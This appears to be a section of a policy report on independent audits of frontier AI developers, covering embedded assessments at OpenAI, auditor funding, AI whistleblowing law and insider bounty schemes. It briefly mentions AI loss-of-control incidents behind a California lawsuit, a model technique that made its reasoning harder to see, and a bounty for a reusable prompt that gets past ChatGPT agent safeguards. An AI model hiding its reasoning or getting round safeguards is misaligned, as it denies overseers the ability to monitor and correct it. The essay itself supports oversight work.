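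OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is valuable, but outsiders will find it hard to check because most unfavourable findings about a model's training also contain confidential details.

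*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* commits the nonprofit Transluce to reporting publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is probably the best single term in any of the published agreements, because it lets readers see each refusal. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to it. The committee is more independent than OpenAI's managers but is still part of OpenAI's governance. Results of tests on internal-only models go only to the committee, so their absence from the public report should not reassure readers.

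### Trade secrets and the company's choices

The companies mainly fear that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. This fear is reasonable because so few organisations do this work and developers compete for the same researchers. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having company staff watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

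Critics object that OpenAI still chooses the assessors, what they can access and what is redacted. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and decides which employees they may interview. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, an AI safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee not on Apollo's approved list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to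 deepen the relationships over time.

The two sides are partly arguing about different restrictions. Background checks, company laptops and limits on working for rivals protect secrets without controlling what the evaluator examines. A list of approved interviewees protects secrets much less, since an evaluator bound to confidentiality can keep a secret whoever reveals it, and the list lets the company steer the evidence. Developers could accept the critics' demands on interviews and still keep most of their protection against leaks. Transluce itself has stated that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

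The arrangement came under strain within three weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly in early December that OpenAI had treated the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said it included the company's largest reinforcement learning run, transcripts, monitoring tools and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A public log of requests, like the one Transluce has promised, would have made the dispute much easier to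 judge.

Nightingale expects Apollo to have to report that it could not reach a conclusion, which would amount to a disclaimer. Under financial auditing standards, that would be a proper result, not a failure by Apollo. Training is only one of Apollo's four subjects, so if access stays as narrow as Meinke describes, Apollo should issue a disclaimer on subversion during internal use even if the training records look clean.

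### Who pays the auditor

Apollo and Goodfire accept money from OpenAI, while METR and Transluce do not. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment should never depend on an audit's results and that no single client should provide a large share of an auditor's income. Other industries often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but there are so few frontier developers that AI auditors would struggle to stay below that cap. For AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

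Refusing a fee removes only part of the pressure, since METR still depends on developers for access and free use of their products. Other business ties can also matter. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention this possible conflict of interest.

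Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than the fee. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with auditors who measured factories' pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own auditor, and many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, though random assignment would be difficult until more organisations can do the audits.

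### What the law requires

NPR reported in late September that no law required outside evaluations of AI models. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and what the state's attorney general described as about 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The lawsuit, like the FTC's subpoenas, may produce documents that no embedded assessor could obtain, and a judge can penalise a refusal to hand them over.

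The European Union doesn't require audits either, but it has stronger powers to obtain evidence. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can therefore penalise a refusal without having to infer why the developer refused, as anti-doping authorities can when an athlete refuses a test.

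The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US Congress, would require embedded evaluation, so developers could no longer decline to invite evaluators. Its effect on concealment would depend on who appoints the evaluators, who settles disputes over access and redactions, and whether a developer pays a penalty for an unjustified refusal. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

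## Do whistleblowing channels bring hidden evidence to light?

An auditor has to suspect that a record exists before asking for it. Sometimes the company's systems show no sign of it, but an employee remembers running a test or saw a colleague delete the results. A whistleblowing channel lets that person report it, inside the company or outside. In other industries, such reports uncover far more fraud than outside auditors do. AI companies have a much shorter history of whistleblowing, and part of it is discouraging.

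### What only an insider can supply

Compute accounting and random sampling would almost certainly miss the undisclosed virus test in the earlier examples. But if an employee says the biology team ran the test in the second week of March, the auditor can read every job the team submitted that week, perhaps a few dozen.

An insider can also explain why a record is missing. If a system card grows vaguer from draft to draft, the auditor can see which words changed, but may need someone who took part in the discussion to say whether a manager asked for the change. Staff also know about decisions that nobody wrote down, and about systems missing from the auditor's lists, such as a cloud account that a partner pays for. At OpenAI, the staff who handled the alert of June 27 knew about a warning that the outside investigators' report on the July incident does not mention.

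However, an employee who knows about the virus test usually doesn't know what the company told the auditor, and may assume that it handed over the results. As far as security allows, the auditor can show staff a list of the tests and incidents the company has disclosed and ask what is missing.

### How often tips uncover fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has studied how frauds come to light for 30 years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. Tips first exposed 43% of these frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. Outside auditors first exposed no more than 3%, although they examined the accounts of 83% of the organisations. In 17% of cases the fraudsters had deleted or withheld electronic files, so an auditor who asked for them might not have received them.

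Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. An AI auditor could also get tips from people outside the developer, such as contractors who grade a model's answers or the staff of a cloud provider.

These figures probably exaggerate how well tips would work in an AI audit. According to ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2026), a summary of the study, each investigator described the largest case they had completed since January 2024 in which they were reasonably sure who was responsible. The study therefore shows how known frauds came to light but not how many went unreported.

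The study also covers frauds that people committed against their own employers. Reporting a colleague who steals helps the company, but an engineer who reports a hidden safety test may delay a release that would make the whole team richer. The study's closest category to hiding a safety test is financial statement fraud, in which staff falsify the organisation's accounts. It made up 6% of cases and went undetected for a median of 24 months, twice as long as frauds in general.

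Reporting channels seem to help. Organisations with a hotline lost a median of $100,000 to each fraud and took 12 months to detect it, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Other controls at organisations with hotlines may explain some of this difference. Fraud training raised the rate of tips by only about a fifth. ACFE states that employees whose organisations offered it were more than twice as likely to submit a useful tip, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training, but this doesn't account for the 67% of organisations that trained their employees in the first place.

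The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays some whistleblowers, and according to its annual reports, about three-quarters or more of the insiders who received awards had first raised the matter within their company or knew that a supervisor was already aware of it. An AI company may therefore already hold a complaint about a missing record when the auditor arrives. The American standard for auditing listed companies requires auditors to ask managers and the board's audit committee about any tips or complaints on financial reporting and how they responded. An auditor of an AI company could ask the same about safety, and request the list of complaints with the outcome of each.

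### Where an insider can report

An insider has four main options. The last column shows whether California's SB 53 protects a report made in each way.

| Channel | What the recipient can do | Main weakness | Named in SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, company hotline or board | Correct the record quickly | Those responsible for the gap may handle the report | Managers, and some colleagues with authority to investigate |
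| Outside auditor | Request the record and change the audit's conclusions | Cannot compel the company to answer | No |
| Regulator or prosecutor | Demand documents and seek penalties | May be slow or lack technical knowledge | Yes: California's attorney general and federal authorities |
| Press or public | Draw attention when other channels fail | Can expose the source and dangerous details | No |

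The gap in the second row matters most for audits. A safety researcher who tells an auditor about a deleted test may have less legal protection than one who tells the attorney general. The audit contract can partly fill the gap if the company promises that staff may contact the auditor without permission and that it will not try to identify those who do. The auditor should run the channel on its own systems and send the contact details to all staff, including those the company has not put forward for interviews.

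Some outside investigations have had no whistleblowing channel. OpenAI commissioned an investigation after its board failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, and he rejoined the board in March 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially. Nobody can know what the investigators would have heard if employees had been able to do so.

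In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend that the board, rather than executives or company lawyers, oversee a company's internal whistleblowing channel, and that whistleblowers receive monthly updates. They think the main reason people don't report is that they expect nothing to happen. An auditor should therefore tell a source whether it followed up the tip, even if it can't reveal what it found.

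### Checking a tip without exposing the source

Suppose an employee tells the auditor that an executive removed the results of a virus test from the shared folder on March 12. If the auditor asks the company for "the virus test deleted on March 12", the company will know that someone talked, and the executive may delete whatever is left. A safer approach has four steps.

1. The auditor asks the source where traces of the test might remain and who else knows about it. It doesn't ask the source to copy files, because the company could treat that as theft.
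2. The auditor collects hashes of a wide set of records.
3. It requests a broad category that includes the test, such as every job that the safety teams ran that quarter, together with the deletion logs for their folders.
4. It bases its finding on those records and leaves the tip out of its report.

The size of the request affects how much the company can infer. Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has spoken to the auditor, and the auditor usually reads a random 3% of safety records. If the deleted test turns up among them, the company should raise its estimate to

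0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 64%

This assumes that an auditor with a tip would always select the test. If the auditor instead asks for all of the quarter's safety tests, as it does in half of its audits anyway, the estimate rises only to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 10%

An auditor who uses public random numbers to choose the sample can't secretly add a record to it. The audit plan should therefore reserve part of every sample for records that the auditor picks without giving reasons. The auditor has to use that part in every audit, because the company would soon notice if it were used only when something was wrong.

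Sometimes an employee's account is the only evidence, and the auditor has to decide whether to rely on it. Under the agreement with OpenAI described earlier, Apollo may not publish such an account unless OpenAI formally confirms it. An auditor without that restriction could say that it received an account it could not corroborate, but only if the source agrees and the wording doesn't help identify them.

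### Small teams and false tips

Only 14% of the tips in ACFE's study were anonymous, and anonymity offers little protection when few people know a secret. If only four people knew about the virus test, the company can question all of them about an unsigned message. The auditor can make the source less conspicuous by asking everyone in the department the same questions. It can also wait until more people have learned about the test, if the delay doesn't put anyone in danger. The auditor should tell the source that a court might order it to reveal their name, since auditors don't generally have the legal privilege that lawyers have.

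Tips can also be wrong. An employee who finds an empty folder may not know that a colleague moved the results, and a few people may invent stories to damage a rival. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the company is hiding a serious problem. If it is, there is a 30% chance that someone reports it, and if it isn't, there is a 5% chance of a false report. After a tip, the probability of a hidden problem is

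(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 40%

A tip can be a strong reason to investigate and still be more likely wrong than right. An auditor who published such tips without checking them would often accuse honest companies.

If an auditor initially sees a 10% chance that a company is hiding evidence, and hidden evidence has a 30% chance of being reported, hearing no reports lowers the auditor's estimate only to about 7.6%. If employees are afraid and the chance of a true report drops to 10%, the estimate falls only to 9.5%. An auditor should therefore not treat an unused hotline as good news, especially at a company where people have reason to keep quiet.

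Insiders can reduce the number of false tips by getting advice before they report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees of AI companies, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. For example, an employee could ask whether a test result is as alarming as it looks before risking their career by reporting it.

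### What the law protects

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting, with reasonable cause, that it has broken this law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to those who use it, and report the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter.

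The law defines catastrophic risk so narrowly that it leaves out many serious problems. An employee who reports that the company hid the virus test would have a good claim to protection, but one who reports that it hid evidence of a model giving dangerous medical advice to individual patients probably wouldn't, unless the company had also broken the law. A general-purpose engineer who noticed the deletion might not count as safety staff. That engineer could still rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees more broadly but mainly covers reports of illegal conduct.

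Concealing information from an auditor is often legal. When an audit is voluntary, an employee may know that the company misled its auditor but be unable to name a law it broke. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House) would protect employees and independent contractors across the United States who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. It would also protect those who report AI-related breaches of federal law.

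Under the bill, employees could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the US attorney general or a member of Congress. An employee who faced retaliation would need to show only that the report contributed to it, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill was still pending in July 2026 and has the same January 2027 deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, support the bill but find several gaps. The gap most relevant to audits is that the bill would probably not protect a researcher at an outside evaluator who sees that a developer has reported its test results selectively, because the researcher doesn't work for the developer. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to non-public systems or safety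 information under a written agreement. That would include the staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce who work on OpenAI's embedded assessments, whether or not OpenAI pays their employers.

The bill's wording on danger leaves another gap because it refers to a company's "failure to appropriately respond". A whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company that had hidden the virus test could point to a meeting about the test and argue that it had responded. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase. They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws such as SB 53, because it currently covers only federal ones.

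Whistleblowers may also stand to lose more than the bill accounts for. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) is equity, meaning shares or similar rights. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity that an employee has not yet fully earned. Employees on work visas can also lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their job, and the bill doesn't address this.

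AIWI's publications differ on whether the law should protect whistleblowers who go to the press. Gitau and colleagues, who include Ganz and Koch, would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. In their guide from the same month, Ganz and Koch advise against such a rule because it would be unprecedented in the United States. That is an overstatement, because American law already protects some public disclosures by federal employees. But a rule for private companies would be harder to pass, and it would have to address the risk that a disclosure about a dangerous model could help someone misuse it.

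The European Union's rules are broader in some respects. Its Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond on the substance within three months. The directive also protects contractors' staff and, under certain conditions, people who go public. However, it covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields, not dangers in general. Protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to begin in August 2026.

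In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's identity. Follow-up questions are useful because a first message often leaves out a detail that an investigator needs, such as the number of the missing job. The office could also use the Commission's powers to obtain evidence when investigating a tip that an auditor could only ask the company about.

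### Contracts and company policies

No published audit of an AI company appears to report that a tip led to a missing record. In the industry's clearest case of insiders exposing hidden evidence, Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreements also forbade signatories to acknowledge that the agreements existed. An investigator who interviewed former employees might therefore have heard no criticism and not known that an agreement prevented it.

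Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI that spring, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer. After the reports, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it had never taken back earned equity and would release former employees from the terms. That July, Anthropic acknowledged using similar clauses in some severance agreements.

In June 2024 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, which Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, appended to his testimony to a Senate committee. The letter asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements, to give staff an anonymous way to report to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied by pointing to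 its anonymous "integrity hotline". The hotline meets only part of the request, because employees who use it are still reporting to the company.

That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. A company can break SEC rules against impeding such reports even if no employee was deterred. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, wrote to Altman to ask about the company's protections for whistleblowers. They said his public comments did not match reports of what OpenAI had done.

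OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic has published one too. Anthropic's safety framework provides for staff to report possible breaches of the framework anonymously. To check how these channels work in practice, an auditor can ask how many reports each one received, how long the company took to respond and what happened to people known to have made a report. The auditor can also agree with the board to send a harmless test report and see whether it reaches the right person.

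### OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. About a week later the company dismissed all three. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the July incident. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

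OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak to the news site The Information, which reported on September 1 that a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model made the model's thinking harder to see. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July incident, of passing information on. They saw that some of the researchers had set their messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing any with outsiders.

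OpenAI says it dismissed the employees for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had violated its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

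The researchers say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. Korbak says a manager told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was part of his job. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it herself. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem.

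Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the specific violations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is sceptical of the company but accepts that it could have legal and ethical reasons for saying little. He also recalls that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. The company reportedly accused Aschenbrenner of leaking, while Aschenbrenner says it was punishing him for taking security concerns to the board.

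None of the three has said that they reported a hidden record, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI treats a whistleblower in the strict sense. SB 53 might not have protected their conversations with METR, because it doesn't list outside evaluators among the people employees may report to. But the firings may affect other staff in much the same way as firing a whistleblower would. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in saying so, but an employee who has read about the phone checks would have good reason to hesitate, whatever the three did.

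In an open letter on October 8, the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow what auditors could see. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and in November it included METR in its embedded assessments. There is no evidence that the dismissals were the reason for METR's narrower scope.

The letter's most practical request was that OpenAI state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has partly done this. When it announced METR's access in October, it told employees that they should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models, according to Hindustan Times. Under such a rule, an engineer who knows about a deleted safety test can tell the evaluator without asking permission, and a company that wants to punish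 the engineer has to show which category the conversation fell into. OpenAI's terms for Apollo set the opposite default for staff who are not on the approved list.

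## Would paying insiders to report concealment work?

An engineer who reports a deleted safety test may lose their job and valuable shares. Legal protection can reduce that loss, and a whistleblowing bounty can offset it. American agencies have long paid bounties to people who report fraud, and the evidence suggests that this brings in more reports without lowering their quality. But the agencies mostly fund these bounties from large fines, and few AI safety rules carry fines of that size.

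AI companies already offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws in their products. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get past the safeguards of its ChatGPT agent on ten biology and chemistry questions with one reusable prompt. A bug bounty can show that a safeguard is weak, but not that the company already knew about the weakness and told its auditor otherwise.

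### How existing schemes pay

The SEC must pay between 10% and 30% of the money it collects to insiders whose original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The awards come from a fund financed by violators' payments. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) gives the example of Merrill Lynch, an American brokerage that had used billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. Insiders reported it, and in 2016 the company paid $415 million. Two years later the SEC awarded three anonymous whistleblowers a total of $83 million, 20% of that amount.

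The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) give these totals for the last two fiscal years, which end in September:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips received | About 27,000 | About 26,000 |
| People who received awards | 48 | 65 |
| Total awarded | Over $60 million | Over $158 million |
| Money the SEC won in its cases | $17.9 billion | $1.1 billion |

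The awards are large but rare. In 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people. It credited one whistleblower with substantially advancing an investigation but paid them nothing, because it had not collected any money when it made the final order. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, a law firm's summary (Smoak, 2026), describes the agency as less generous than in its years of blockbuster awards, despite the rise in 2026. Awards will probably shrink if the SEC keeps winning so little money in its cases.

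The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government, on the government's behalf, in a case known as a *qui tam* suit. The company may have to pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties. According to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025), the whistleblower receives 15–25% of the proceeds if the government takes over the case and 25–30% if it doesn't.

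Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits in fiscal 2025. The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* attributes more than $5.3 billion of that year's settlements and judgments to whistleblowers' suits. The government may never collect some of the year's total, because it includes judgments under appeal, including one for $1.6 billion, according to TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. The suits also face a constitutional challenge. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected one argument against them and sent two others back to the lower court, according to the National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*.

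The False Claims Act and the SEC's whistleblower program could already reward some insiders at AI companies. A developer that lied about its safety tests to win a federal contract might face a False Claims Act suit, and one that misled investors about them might face SEC enforcement. Neither scheme would normally cover a developer that misled only a voluntary auditor.

### What studies of rewards found

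*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) identifies who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

The government pays many medical bills, so employees who report fraud in health care can often claim a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act. In the study's sample, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those elsewhere. The gap fits the idea that money encourages reporting, but it could have other causes, because health care differs from other industries in many ways. Health care also supplied only a small part of the sample. Employees might want compensation because reporting can damage their careers. Of the whistleblowers in the study whose names became known, 82% were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties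 changed significantly.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of money. American appeals courts have interpreted the False Claims Act differently, and some rulings raised the reward a whistleblower could expect in that court's region. The paper compares suits in regions with and without such rulings. Where the expected reward rose, whistleblowers filed more suits, the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share, and more of them ended in settlements. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

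Grunewald cites research suggesting that the SEC's programme has reduced false financial reporting and deterred insider trading, though he says its effect on lawbreaking is understudied. All this evidence comes from fields where a court can assign a monetary value to the wrongdoing. It supports paying insiders in general, but gives little indication of whether a reward would work when the hidden fact is a safety test that harmed nobody.

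### Proposals for AI

The most developed proposal for AI concerns smuggled chips. In June 2025, Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued for a scheme like the SEC's to enforce American controls on exporting advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces these controls, had a single officer to inspect and investigate across Southeast Asia and Australasia. Staff at chip resellers and data centres know much more about where the chips go. Grunewald estimates that an insider could have earned more than $150 million by reporting that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, was making chips for China's Huawei, even if half the chips had already been made.

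He was supporting a bill by Senators Rounds and Warner, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of any fine the government collects. The Senate passed it on May 20, 2026, according to Congress Docket, and it was pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The bill covers export violations and wouldn't reward someone who reported a hidden safety test. California's SB 53 and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover some reports of that kind, but they protect whistleblowers without paying them. Ganz and Koch's recommendations for AI whistleblowing laws don't include rewards either.

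Brundage and colleagues include bounties only at AAL-4, as rewards for reporting "unaccounted compute or theft". They don't say how large the bounties should be or who should pay them. But bounties don't need the untested hardware that makes AAL-4 infeasible today, so a government or a group of developers could introduce them much sooner.

Undeclared computing is a good target for bounties because many people have to know about it. Suppose 50 electricians, technicians and engineers know about a secret data centre, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If a bounty doubles each person's chance to 4%, the chance that someone reports it rises to 87%. For a deleted virus test that only four people know about, the same bounty raises the chance from 8% to only 15%. A company could respond by telling fewer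 people, but this would be hard with a data centre, which needs many staff.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more radical scheme, fine-insured bounties, on his blog *Overcoming Bias*. The law sets a fine for each offence and pays it as a bounty to whoever proves the offence. Everyone must hold insurance that covers the fine, so the bounty can always be paid. If the law required a developer to insure itself against a $100 million fine for concealment, and an insurer put the risk at 2% a year, the premium would be at least $2 million a year. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's records, and to charge more if the developer refused.

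This would solve a problem that worries Grunewald, since many chip smugglers are small foreign resellers that couldn't pay a large fine. It matters less for the leading AI developers, which could pay without insurance. An insurer also might not help an auditor, because if it discovered concealment after selling the policy, it would lose $100 million by letting anyone prove it.

### An insider's decision

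Suppose an engineer at an AI company holds $3 million in unvested shares, which the company can cancel if the engineer leaves. Reporting a hidden test carries a 50% risk of losing them and a 20% chance of earning a reward. On average, the engineer gains from reporting only if

0.20 × reward > 0.50 × $3 million

The reward must therefore exceed $7.5 million. If it is 30% of a penalty, the penalty must exceed $25 million, and if it is 10%, the penalty must exceed $75 million.

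Even if California paid out 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the reward would be only $300,000. With a 20% chance of success, it would be worth $60,000 on average, which would justify only a 2% risk of losing the shares. At that rate, the state would have to impose the maximum penalty for 25 violations to fund a $7.5 million reward.

European penalties are large enough to fund rewards. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $150 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. But EU law does not entitle the person who reported the company to a share of the fine.

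Whether rewards would work depends heavily on the assumptions. Ganz and Koch's figures for the median engineer at Anthropic imply about $1.1 million in equity over four years, a common vesting period. At the same risks, that engineer would need a reward above $2.75 million, so the penalty would have to exceed about $9 million. Shares granted before a rise in the company's value could be worth far more. Some people speak out without any reward, as Daniel Kokotajlo did after leaving OpenAI.

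Most people would need more than the average-based figure, because losing most of their savings hurts more than an equal gain helps. Suppose the first engineer has $4 million, including the shares, and values each doubling of wealth equally (logarithmic utility). Assume also that losing the shares doesn't affect the chance of a reward.

| Chance of earning a reward | Reward needed to break even on average | Reward this cautious engineer needs |
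|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7.5 million | $61.5 million |
| 40% | $3.75 million | $8.9 million |
| 60% | $2.5 million | $4.0 million |

Tripling the chance of payment reduces the reward that the cautious engineer needs by a factor of 15. A scheme that reliably pays moderate sums would therefore attract more people like this engineer than one that occasionally pays a fortune. If the money arrives after five years and the engineer discounts future money at 10% a year, the reward needed rises from $7.5 million to about $12 million.

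### Who else could pay

A government can pay from general funds. In October 2026 the Department of Justice launched a programme that pays $10,000 to $30,000 for information leading to criminal charges in health care and federal benefits fraud, with $25 million from the Treasury. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026), the department can pay once it unseals the charges, without waiting for a conviction or a fine. This makes payment quicker and more likely, but the amounts are far too small to motivate AI engineers. Even a guaranteed $30,000 would offset only a 1% risk of losing $3 million.

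The developer could fund the reward through its audit contract. It could place $30 million with an independent trustee and agree that the trustee will pay $10 million to any insider who shows that the company withheld a relevant record from the auditor. An honest company would get its deposit back at the end of the audit. A company might agree because investors and customers would trust a clean audit more if they knew its staff could have earned $10 million by exposing a withheld record. Developers could also pay into a shared fund, which would let smaller companies take part.

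Philanthropists could offer rewards without anyone's permission, but they would be asking employees to break confidentiality agreements. The developer might sue both the employee and the funder, so a private reward is much safer when the developer has agreed to it in advance.

### Setting the terms

**Eligibility.** Reward schemes often exclude the people who know most about concealment. Under the chips bill, staff who learn of a violation through compliance or internal audit work normally cannot claim a reward, because finding violations is their job. A similar rule at an AI company might exclude many safety researchers. The bill has a useful exception for people who reported the problem to a supervisor or senior compliance officer at least 120 days earlier. It also makes exceptions when the company is obstructing an investigation or serious financial harm is likely.

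People who took part in the concealment pose a similar difficulty. The engineer who deleted the test on a manager's orders may be the only one who can prove it. The Department of Justice's new programme excludes anyone who "meaningfully participated" in the crime, while the SEC can pay participants but may reduce their awards, as it did in four cases in 2025. The SEC's approach suits AI audits better, provided that the manager who ordered the deletion can't profit from it.

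The auditor's own staff should not be eligible for the bounty. Otherwise, an auditor who found a missing record could earn more by leaving it out of the report and claiming the bounty.

The SEC pays a whistleblower only after a successful case with large enough sanctions. An AI bounty could set a simpler condition if the developer has attested that a list of its safety tests is complete. The whistleblower would then only have to direct the auditor to a test missing from the list. The auditor could confirm the omission from the scheduler's records without deciding whether anyone meant to deceive. If the whistleblower reported undeclared chips, the auditor could visit the site and count them.

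The terms should also set a threshold for which omissions qualify, such as leaving out any test that the company's own policy requires before release. Otherwise staff could claim rewards for trivial omissions, and the company would protect itself by sending the auditor masses of worthless records.

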